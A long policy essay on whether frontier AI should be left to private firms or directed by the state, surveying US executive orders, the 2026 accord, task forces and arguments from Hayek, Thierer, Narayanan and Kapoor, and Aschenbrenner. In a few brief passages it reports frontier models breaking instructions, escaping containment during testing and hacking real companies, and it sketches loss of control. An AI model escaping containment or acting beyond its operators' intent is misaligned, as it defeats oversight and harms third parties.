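# Laissez-faire or state-directed AI development, and whether a system no one can control is useful

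## The question and the range of answers

Two questions underlie the debate over who should develop advanced artificial intelligence: how useful a powerful tool is if nobody can direct it, and who should make sure that somebody can. A few companies train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier models. Some people want to leave that work to the companies and the competition between them. Others want governments to steer it, own part of it, or do it themselves.

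Both camps appeal to usefulness. Defenders of private development say that customers will not pay for a system they cannot steer, so developers have a strong incentive to build systems that obey. Defenders of state direction answer that a system can satisfy its customers and still harm other people. Each camp also claims that its approach is safer and holds someone accountable for damage. Much of the argument depends on what it means to wield a system, that is, to be able to make it do what one intends, keep it from doing other things, and stop it.

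### Disobedience, prohibition and veto

A system can be impossible to wield for three unrelated reasons, and people on both sides often slide from one to another without noticing.

The most familiar is disobedience, in which the system does not reliably follow anyone's instructions. TVW, Washington State's public-affairs broadcaster, has reported that frontier models violated their instructions during testing and in some cases broke out of containment and hacked into real companies. The most extreme form of disobedience is loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions and they can neither correct nor stop it.

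Prohibition is different because the system may follow every instruction it gets, but a law, an order or an agreement forbids its holder to use it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, gives an example from the federal review of new models that leading developers accepted in August 2026. During a review of up to 30 days, the developer's own employees would reportedly have only limited access to the model they had built. This limit could apply even if nothing was wrong with the model.

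Under a veto, whoever holds the system can use it for most things, but another party can refuse particular uses. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* (March 2026) covers a student debate at Harvard that was partly about this arrangement. Some participants objected that makers of artillery and rifles have no say in how commanders use them, and that bringing AI companies into decisions about lethal force would give those companies such a say. The Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic have a dispute of this kind over who decides how AI is used.

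A model's disobedience and a supplier's veto need largely different remedies. Disobedience is an engineering problem, and changing the owner does not fix it. If a government seized a laboratory to end a supplier's veto, the models would still disobey in whatever ways the laboratory had failed to correct. Better engineering does not remove a veto and may even strengthen it, because a model that follows its developer's rules more faithfully also refuses the customer more reliably.

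The slide occurred in the Harvard debate when other participants replied to the complaint about vetoes. They said that the military, not the companies, should build the law of armed conflict into the models, through purchasing requirements or direct control. They answered the question of whose rules a model should follow, but assumed that it would follow them, which the testers have been unable to guarantee.

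### From general law to a national project

In this debate, laissez-faire means leaving AI development to private firms under general law, with few or no rules specific to AI. State direction means a government decides what advanced AI to build, who builds it and what for. Most serious proposals fall somewhere between the two.

| Step | What the government can do | What the company still decides |
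|---|---|---|
| General law only | Enforce the rules that bind any business, such as those on fraud, negligence, hacking and competition | What to build, how to test it and when to release it |
| Disclosure duties | Make developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | The same things, with outsiders watching |
| Mandatory testing | Require tests or audits of a model | Whether to release a model that did badly |
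| Power to block | Forbid the training, internal use or release of a model | What to develop and put forward |
| Government equity | Hold shares, take part of the profits or enter a binding partnership | Daily management, with the state as part-owner |
| Compulsory orders | Require a company to supply something, or to serve the government first | What to do with its remaining capacity |
| Single national project | Choose the systems, the builders and the uses, in one programme that replaces competing private efforts | Little at the frontier, except as a contractor |

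Two of the boundaries matter most. Under the options up to mandatory testing, a company may have to publish an embarrassing result but can still ship the model, whereas a power to block lets an official refuse. European Union regulators already hold some power of this sort over general-purpose models. The effect of a refusal depends on what it covers. Nolan describes internal deployment, a company's use of its own unreleased model, as a blind spot in many earlier proposals, and an agency that could forbid only release could not prevent it.

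The other boundary is between forbidding and commanding. A regulator who can block a model can't make anyone build a better one. Demanding a product requires the power to issue compulsory orders, which American presidents have had since the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets them require companies to give priority to national-defence orders.

Equity is the hardest step to place on the scale. Nationalisation, or government ownership of AI companies, can be "hard", meaning outright, or "soft", through stakes, profit shares or binding partnerships. A government with a small, non-voting stake has less say over a given model than a regulator who can block it. Equity still ranks higher on the scale because the state has entered the business and now has an interest in its profits as well as its conduct. Governments can also take these steps out of order. One could buy shares in a developer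 without requiring it to undergo any tests.

A ban does not belong on the scale between laissez-faire and state direction, because people who want one think neither companies nor governments should build the system. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wrote on 4 November 2026 that the new Congress should begin with a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. A ban takes state power to enforce, but a government that directs development wants the system built. A regulator with the power to block models also wants it built and expects some models to pass.

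Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, told TVW that the field is trying to build AI far smarter than all humans and that "we don't know how to do that safely," the premise on which such a view usually rests. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers fears of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown and centralised control of AI the biggest danger. His worry is at least as strong an argument against a single national project as against a ban.

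### The United States in December 2026

The US federal government stood close to the laissez-faire end. The outgoing Republican Congress had mostly promoted AI development and declined to restrict it, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Several states had imposed requirements on developers that the federal government had not. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a wave of state laws that require transparency plans, reports of critical incidents and, in Illinois, safety audits. Trump has signed executive orders to limit such state regulation.

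#### Voluntary checks before release

Federal officials examine some models before public release, if the developer agrees. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Lawyers at Ropes & Gray (2026) called it the first time the administration had directly engaged with evaluating frontier models before deployment.

The order told the Treasury to work with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency on a classified way of measuring what models can do in cyber operations, and to set a threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, stresses that early government access to models above the threshold is voluntary for developers. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration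 with AI Developers*, and a developer may ask in advance whether its model will. If it does, officials can have the model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House on 4 August and agreed to the resulting framework. The administration does not plan to publish it, so the public knows about it only through people familiar with the talks. Nolan reports that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national-security risk, though her source said nobody had clearly defined either phrase. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside it, including the Chinese releases that worry US officials most.

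Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the arrangement. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that oversight belongs in a civilian agency where people can question it, not inside the national-security apparatus.

If Thierer is right, the United States in effect has a power to block. He is wrong on the terms of the June order, because a developer can decline the review. He could still be right in practice, depending on what happens to a company that declines. Smaller laboratories already fear that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" models, which would put enough pressure on developers to accept review even without a statute. Outsiders cannot settle the point because the text is unpublished, which is a fair complaint against the framework.

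The government also has its own testing centre, which was founded as the US AI Safety Institute and has been renamed twice. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Lawyers at WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), expect the next Congress to ask what model evaluations the centre is doing and how far recent changes in leadership and staff have affected its independence.

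#### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes what does not;
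- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and sees that somebody acts on them.

This is close to what a mandatory testing law might contain, but no law requires it. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, which appears to let each company choose its own auditor and tests. The signatories conceded only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. Crowell & Moring compare the document with the voluntary commitments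 that President Biden obtained from similar companies in 2023, when the models were much weaker.

The accord's wording also bears on what "wield" means. In the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the companies undertook to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended", which presumably means as the developer intends. The four layers deal with disobedience but leave open who may prohibit a use and whether a supplier may veto what its customer wants to do.

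#### Two task forces

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. It deals with AI in general rather than specifically with systems that outthink humanity. The name can mislead because an executive order of 29 September had required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force. The other senior members are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), which gives no budget figure. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a reported charter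 that adds Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, with former AI czar David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. It also notes that the White House has released no detailed information about the group.

The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which puts the deadline at the start of February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. It will not be an AI research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, so it is not the start of a national project. Its charter reportedly raises the question of whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards, which would be a step toward state direction. The charter also calls for examining the harm that excessive regulation might do. Trahan told CNN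 that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress.

The Justice Department has a task force of its own, which it created by a memorandum of 13 October and announced on 5 November. National Law Review sets out six functions. The task force is to:

- organise the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI;
- keep its offices from colliding over the same cases;
- recommend priorities for enforcement;
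- act as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force;
- absorb an earlier AI task force, from January, and coordinate the department's own civil lawsuits;
- write guidance on prosecutions and advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation".

This is an application of general law, which still operates under a laissez-faire approach. The memorandum targets foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. It therefore mainly concerns people who use AI effectively to do harm. A model that broke into a company against its developer's wishes would not fit this description well, because it is unclear who would have engaged in the unlawful conduct. Department offices may also have to notify the task force before they open an AI investigation or bring charges, which National Law Review expects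 to slow cases down.

#### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and Trump promised to veto their bills, according to Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. They take over in January 2027, so the old majority still sat in December. According to WilmerHale's client alert of 24 November, Democrats will have 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate. They would then need five Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most legislation requires. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 12 Republicans in the Senate and 34 in the House.

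In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judged that the election had made strong AI legislation much more likely, though he did not think AI had decided many votes. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, written by lawyers at Foley & Lardner, expects hearings and subpoenas first and says many bills may fail to become law before the 2028 elections. The vote count supports this caution, at least for bills without Republican sponsors.

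The proposals fall in the middle of the scale. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection, which would be a disclosure duty if it had the force of law. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal standards and independent audits before release. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan favours a technical agency with enforcement authority like the Food and Drug Administration's, and other Democrats want AI companies to operate under a federal charter, as banks do. Either plan could amount to a power to block, depending on how Congress drafted it. None of these proposals would have the federal government buy a stake in a developer, command its output or build a frontier model itself.

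## The case for leaving AI development to private firms

The main argument against letting governments direct AI is one that the economist Friedrich Hayek made against central economic planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that a panel of experts with good statistics could not run an economy better than markets do, because it could never obtain most of the knowledge it would need.

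### Knowledge that no planner can collect

Hayek accepted planning itself, since every business plans. He asked whether one authority should plan for everybody or many people should plan separately, in competition. His answer depended on which arrangement would use more of the existing knowledge.

Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, although somebody would still have to choose them. But much other knowledge is of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a plant manager knows which machine is idle. Such facts change daily, and statistics can't convey them to a central office because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter to the decision. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide.

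That person knows little about the rest of the economy, but prices provide enough information to act on. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price goes up. Manufacturers far away then use less tin, even if nobody orders them to and they don't know why it became scarce.

In AI, Hayek's argument applies first to the choice of research methods. No one knows in advance which approach will work. A government with a single programme would have to rank the candidates, presumably by asking leading researchers, who have been badly wrong before. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that the field sidelined neural networks, the basis of today's models, for many decades. If funding comes from several independent sources, someone can keep working on an idea that most experts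 think is hopeless. But AI research had no single central plan in those decades, and researchers still concentrated on the popular ideas.

The argument is strongest for products, because much of what an organisation knows is in its employees' heads and has never been written down. When factories got electric power, the gains took almost 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because owners first had to rearrange whole buildings around the production line and change how they hired and trained people. They worked out how to do this by experiment, industry by industry. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a tool for predicting sepsis from Epic, a medical software company. It did well in the company's own checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect the infection. People on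 a ward could have pointed that out. Epic is a private firm, so the episode is better evidence for leaving choices to hospitals than for leaving them to software companies.

Safeguards also depend on local knowledge. A model that drafts a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from phishing, a fraud that tricks people into giving away passwords. A rule imposed on the model by an authority would either block legitimate work or miss the fraud. Email filters, browsers and trained employees are closer to the attack and can catch more of it.

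Hayek's argument has two limits. First, prices reflect only costs that somebody pays, and a developer who endangers strangers may pay nothing for that danger, which economists call an externality. Second, knowledge about frontier models is not very dispersed, because a handful of companies hold it. Hayek had a low opinion of handing the planning to an organised industry, a "halfway house" that he said few people like when they see it. He was also willing to trust experts on scientific questions, and whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid is close to that kind of question. His argument is therefore much stronger against officials who choose AI products than against officials who test models.

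### Thierer on ownership, and LeCun on control of information

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer drew on this tradition to argue against both "hard" and "soft" nationalisation. When he wrote it on 8 June, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of the largest AI companies, and Trump's officials had reportedly discussed acquiring shares or a cut of the profits. Thierer objected that every version of nationalisation rests on the premise that AI is too important to leave to competition.

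He regards competition as a way of finding things out. Companies try different ideas, most of which nobody could have judged beforehand, and customers' choices show which ones were worth having. A few years ago, the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms. In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) cite old headlines about Yahoo having won the search wars and whether MySpace would ever lose its monopoly. They ask what would have happened if the government had invested in those companies as its champions.

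A government that co-owns AI systems has to decide which firms to support, which technical solutions to develop and which applications are acceptable. Thierer expects firms to respond by courting officials. His best evidence comes from Alfred Kahn, an economist who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry gradually comes to confuse the public's interest with that of the existing companies. President Carter later appointed Kahn to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. Kahn concluded that the airlines' hold on the board was so strong that only abolishing the board would help passengers, and he worked with fellow Democrats to abolish it.

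That history is good evidence about officials who decide which firms may compete and at what price, but weaker evidence about safety testing, which need not limit the number of competitors. Thierer also assumes that nationalisation would bring licences, reviews and compliance mandates, though a government can buy shares without imposing any of them.

His last objection concerns speech. People increasingly use AI to find, write and understand things, so an official who can influence a developer can influence what its models produce for them. Thierer reports that the administration has already used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open, and he expects similar pressure over AI output. He also points to Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and a comedian's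 remarks about Trump. Carr's leverage came from licensing rather than shares, so if the comparison is sound, it is about as strong an argument against a licensing agency for AI as against public ownership.

Yann LeCun has a related but broader worry about centralised control. He told TVW that AI "will mediate all of our information diet". If most people learned about the world through one assistant, whoever set its rules could decide what they came across, and people would have little to compare it with. Several independent assistants would at least disagree with one another. Better engineering does not reduce the danger LeCun describes, because it comes from a system that its controller can use very well. Private ownership does not reduce it either if one or two companies end up supplying everyone. His reasoning supports having many developers, whether or not they are private, and a government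 that wanted to act on it might need to break up a company or pay for public alternatives.

### Usability, accountability and safety

Supporters of private development often make three claims in one breath, although each could fail while the others hold.

Supporters of private development argue that buyers reject tools that do not obey. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a system important decisions only after it has handled minor ones well, so they should reject disobedient systems early. This argument applies only to disobedience that buyers can see and have reason to object to.

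The two authors cite self-driving cars as support. Waymo deployed cautiously and leads its field, while Cruise was more aggressive, had a worse safety record and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. They think safety helped cause these results. But Cruise fell behind largely because regulators revoked its licence, so customers' choices don't fully explain its decline.

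Supporters argue that private firms are more accountable than governments because customers can leave a bad supplier at once, while citizens who dislike a government programme must wait for an election. Anyone a company injures can also sue for damages. The Advocates' *Freedom First*, a libertarian case against AI regulation, argues that fraud, consumer-protection and civil-rights laws already cover harms done with AI. Huddleston and DeHaven want policymakers to check what existing law covers before writing new rules. They also warn that when the government owns shares in a company, a regulator may hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower their value. Thierer cites a finding by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that political interference in state-owned companies leads to "unclear lines of responsibility".

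These are real problems with public ownership, but private development has problems too. Someone whose hospital is hacked with another person's AI was never the developer's customer, so they can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. They would have to go to court and show who caused the harm, which can be difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people can usually tell when a faulty product caused a vehicle accident, but researchers still disagree about how social media has affected its users.

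Supporters of private development argue that it is safer because many independent developers will find and repair faults faster than one authority. Software security offers the best precedent. Fuzzers, programs that search other software for flaws, have long found them better than unaided people can, and anyone can download them. Defenders know their own systems and could use these tools to find and repair flaws before attackers got in. Having a variety of models would also help. In the 2000s worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows, and a country whose services all depended on one approved model would have the same weakness. If only a few companies could build advanced models, only their researchers would have the access that serious safety work requires.

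Much of this depends on openness, however. A rival or a university can't repair a model it can't inspect, and the strongest American models are closed. The claim also assumes that the first failure is small enough to learn from. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under uncertainty, says there is "something to" the idea that competition will make developers responsible. That seems about right for faults that are visible and easy to fix.

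### Narayanan and Kapoor's middle position

Thierer's essay links to Narayanan and Kapoor's work as a source of more sensible policies than nationalisation. They oppose licences for AI models, but their reasons differ from his, and they want more regulation than he appears to.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, meaning one like electricity or the internet, whose effects could still be enormous. Laboratories may improve their methods quickly, but the effects on society arrive only as people build products and organisations change how they work, which takes decades. That leaves time for ordinary rules. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to prevent many accidents and want safety regulation to fill the gaps. They point out that competition made steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants dangerous for as long as companies could push the costs onto others, and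 that regulation stopped this. They favour transparency requirements, failure reports, whistleblower protection and audits.

Their main recommendation is resilience, meaning defences that limit harm whatever its source. Software companies can pay people who report flaws, and hospitals, schools and power grids can get help testing their systems. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders. These measures would work against attackers using a stolen model or no AI at all, and would partly work against a model acting against its developer's wishes.

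Some advocates of private development oppose the alternative of keeping powerful models in a few trusted hands, which they call nonproliferation. They think it fails because the methods are widely known, training keeps getting cheaper and criminals ignore licensing rules. A single leak of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, would also leave a country that relied on scarcity with no other protection. They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people reject, and they regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk.

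They returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026). It was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers could justify barring companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it:

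- restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but have not yet seen;
- burdens those who build a tool instead of those who misuse it;
- avoids normal lawmaking, for instance by emergency declaration or executive order.

An intervention that meets all three conditions needs a much stronger justification than one that meets only one. They place voluntary testing before release fairly low on their scale, and accept that it could give defenders time to prepare. They also consider export controls on AI chips modest.

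They object to what follows if a government relies on such measures. Controlling nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it worked as well as it did because enriched uranium is hard to get. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck and that rival states can match the best models within months. A government determined to keep dangerous abilities scarce would therefore have to restrict open-weight models next, and then perhaps ordinary paid access. They recall that American officials once tried to limit encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those limits, and encryption later made online banking possible.

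The same essay argues that governments neglect resilience because it takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and Washington is bad at all three. A president can invoke the Defense Production Act alone, and many people find it satisfying that the burden falls on the companies that created the risk. This diagnosis is plausible, but it weakens the proposal. If the federal government can't manage ordinary policy, turning down extraordinary powers may leave the country with neither. The essay accepts this when it warns that politicians who put off resilience will be forced into harsher and less effective measures.

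Their 2025 essay has two other gaps. It excludes military AI, where the demand for state control is strongest. It also locates most of the danger in deployment, after customers have had a chance to reject bad systems, yet the models that TVW described as hacking into real companies did so during testing. Resilience still helps in such cases, since better-defended companies would have been harder to break into, but customer screening does not, because no customer had adopted the models yet. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the original essay stays popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and the reply's author admits to sharing that wish.

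Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the largest risk in their advice. They sort resilience measures into four groups and say that three will help whatever AI turns out to be. They concede that the fourth, which includes open models and competition among regulators, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would still pursue it, but cautiously, and be ready to change course.

### How the argument became federal policy

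The Trump administration adopted the market case in July 2025. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) aimed to create conditions for "private-sector-led innovation" and declared AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It recommended that agencies find and repeal rules that held AI back, and that they consider a state's AI laws when making funding decisions. It let developers choose between open and closed release but encouraged open models, partly so that start-ups would not depend on a single supplier.

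Other parts of the plan fit the free-market theory less well. The plan called for a review of Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigations begun under President Biden, to make sure they did not advance "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". Under the free-market theory, regulators and courts should respond to harm by enforcing general law, but this recommendation called for a regulator to enforce it less. The plan also told agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems are "free from top-down ideological bias". An official has to decide what counts as bias, which is the kind of influence over speech that Thierer fears, although the rule covers only government purchases.

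The plan also gave the government an active role, with sections on investing in research into how models work and how to control them, building up the testing of AI, and keeping the government at the forefront of evaluating national-security risks. It listed a lack of clear standards as one reason hospitals and other large organisations were slow to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about small drones, which spread rapidly after federal aviation officials wrote clear rules for them in 2016.

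State legislatures were the administration's next concern. Construction Dive reported that in July 2025 the Senate removed a moratorium on state AI regulation from a large budget bill. Trump then tried to get a similar result by executive order. The order of 11 December 2025, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it federal policy to seek a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI in place of fifty state regimes. A president can't repeal a state's law, so the order worked through lawsuits, money and proposals:

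- the Justice Department had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws;
- the Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones;
- states on that list would lose some federal broadband money, and agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to other grants;
- the FCC would consider a national disclosure standard that overrides state laws, and the FTC would explain when federal law overrides state rules that make models alter truthful answers;
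- White House advisers would draft a bill to override conflicting state laws, leaving alone those on child safety, most data-centre matters and the states' own use of AI.

The practical argument for the order is fair, because a start-up with ten employees will struggle more than Google to comply with fifty sets of rules. Huddleston and DeHaven also want to avoid a patchwork. But Hayek's reasoning applies to rules as well as products. If nobody knows which safeguards work, there is some case for letting Illinois and Colorado try different ones. Narayanan and Kapoor favour several regulators over one, and credit a mixture of federal, state and local oversight with helping self-driving cars develop safely. The administration wanted companies to experiment but states to follow uniform rules, and it sought that uniformity by executive order after the Senate had declined to impose it.

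### The government as shareholder

Less than six months later, on 5 June, Trump said the government might take direct stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* quotes his remark that on economics he and Sanders had "certain things that aren't that far apart".

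David Sacks, who had signed the Action Plan's introduction and since left his post as AI czar, also warned against nationalisation, Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*. Thierer quotes him as saying that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward". The word "already" makes it unlikely that he meant Sanders alone.

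Free-market writers criticized the Republican version at least as strongly. Huddleston and DeHaven count more than 20 companies in which the administration has taken or sought stakes since 2025, and they blame those deals for setting the precedent that Sanders wants to use. They doubt that a company can sell shares to the government voluntarily when the same government awards its contracts, enforces antitrust law against it and decides on its data centres. This is a good argument, and it also applies to developers that volunteer their models for federal review before release, because they are dealing with the same government.

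The administration could reply that a small stake without voting rights leaves private managers in charge, and that taxpayers deserve some of the gains. That would fit the Action Plan's wording, if not its spirit. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don't Put the Government on the Cap Table* answers that the public would also share the losses. Thierer described how that could happen in the R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration's proposed stake in OpenAI*, a response to news that officials were moving to take 5 percent of the company. He said the leading laboratories were still unprofitable, and that if investors lost faith in AI, a firm partly owned by the government might ask taxpayers for a rescue. A rescue would keep a company in business after customers and investors had given up on it, and competition can't sort good ideas from bad ones unless the bad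 ones are allowed to fail.

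## The case for state direction

Advocates of state direction worry about a government that has no share in an AI company, no models of its own and little say over the models it uses, while free-market writers worry about what officials would do with a share.

Advocates of state direction argue that AI is not usable if the state must depend on a tool that other people control. Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, argues in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* that only the state has enough power to match the AI companies' owners, and that those owners are trying to make the state dependent on AI. Public ownership could remove a supplier's veto over how the state uses AI, but it would not stop an AI system from disobeying.

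Advocates say state direction is more accountable because voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. The value of that power depends on what voters can find out. They could judge a public fund that publishes its accounts, but they would struggle to judge a classified weapons programme.

Advocates of state direction argue that it is safer because a single authority can slow down. A company that holds a model back for more tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, but a single project has no domestic rival. Some forms of state direction leave competing companies in place and so lack this advantage.

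| Proposal | Who commands | Who pays | Who owns the models | Problem it should solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National-security project | The government, with its defence and intelligence agencies | Congress, in large part | Probably a joint venture of companies and government | Foreign theft, and private command of a decisive weapon |
| Half public ownership | Company managers, with a public commission able to block them | Existing shareholders, whose stakes halve | Companies that the public half owns | Private control of AI and of the profits from it |
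| Smaller federal stakes | Company managers | Companies that give up shares | Companies that the government partly owns | Gains from AI that reach only investors |
| Full nationalisation | The government | The former owners, who get nothing | The government | The owners' political power |
| Public capacity | Agencies over public systems, companies over their own | Taxpayers | Each side owns its own | Dependence on a few suppliers |
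| Central project for safety | The US government, ideally under a board that can refuse | The government, or allies and companies jointly | The project or partnership | Accidents, and rivalry that rushes safety work |

### A national-security project

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea of a national project to a wide audience with *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every kind of intellectual work, and that superintelligence would follow shortly afterwards. He offered this as a forecast more than a recommendation. He wrote that he would almost never favour heavy government involvement in an industry, and that he had felt the same about AI until he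 worked at an AI laboratory.

Aschenbrenner expected Washington to move late and then very fast, as it did over Covid, when Congress went from near indifference to spending more than a tenth of GDP within weeks. The trigger for AI might be a model hacking critical systems on its own, or the discovery that Chinese spies had been inside the leading laboratories. The companies would then "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge their efforts. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. The researchers would not have to become government employees. Aschenbrenner compared their relationship with the government to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggested a joint venture between the laboratories, the cloud companies and the government.

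Trillions of dollars would be far more than earlier national projects cost. The Manhattan and Apollo programmes each peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, which The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* puts at about $100 billion today. That is roughly one year of the investment committed to Stargate, a single data-centre venture.

Aschenbrenner's most concrete reason for state direction is the risk of theft. He doubts that a private company could keep a model's weights from a determined Chinese intelligence service. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, calling it almost certain that the Chinese Communist Party has already penetrated every American frontier laboratory. Aschenbrenner's proposed safeguards include extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in sealed government rooms, limits on researchers' freedom to leave,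 and guards for the data centres.

His other main reason is that if superintelligence is going to be the most powerful weapon in the world, a chief executive should no more control it than Elon Musk should control the nuclear arsenal. He acknowledges that the government could abuse such a weapon, but points out that countries do not restrain their governments by letting private companies keep nuclear arsenals. They rely on courts, elections, and officers who refuse illegal orders, and these have lasted for centuries. He says the AI laboratories' own special governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably means OpenAI, whose board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and soon reinstated him.

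Aschenbrenner would not reserve AI for the government permanently. He expects companies to develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period is over, just as Boeing used what it had learned from building military bombers to build the 707 airliner.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The Commission's emphasis on racing differs somewhat from the position of Aschenbrenner, who wanted a lead partly so that the country could use some of it to work on safety. He imagines leaders who see ambiguous warning signs in a model and must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as they receive intelligence that China has stolen the weights. Officials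 whose mandate is to win a race would find it hard to choose the delay.

By December 2026 Washington had started no such project, though the forecast could still come true. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Altman said in March that it might be better if the government built AGI, but that this did not seem very likely on the current path.

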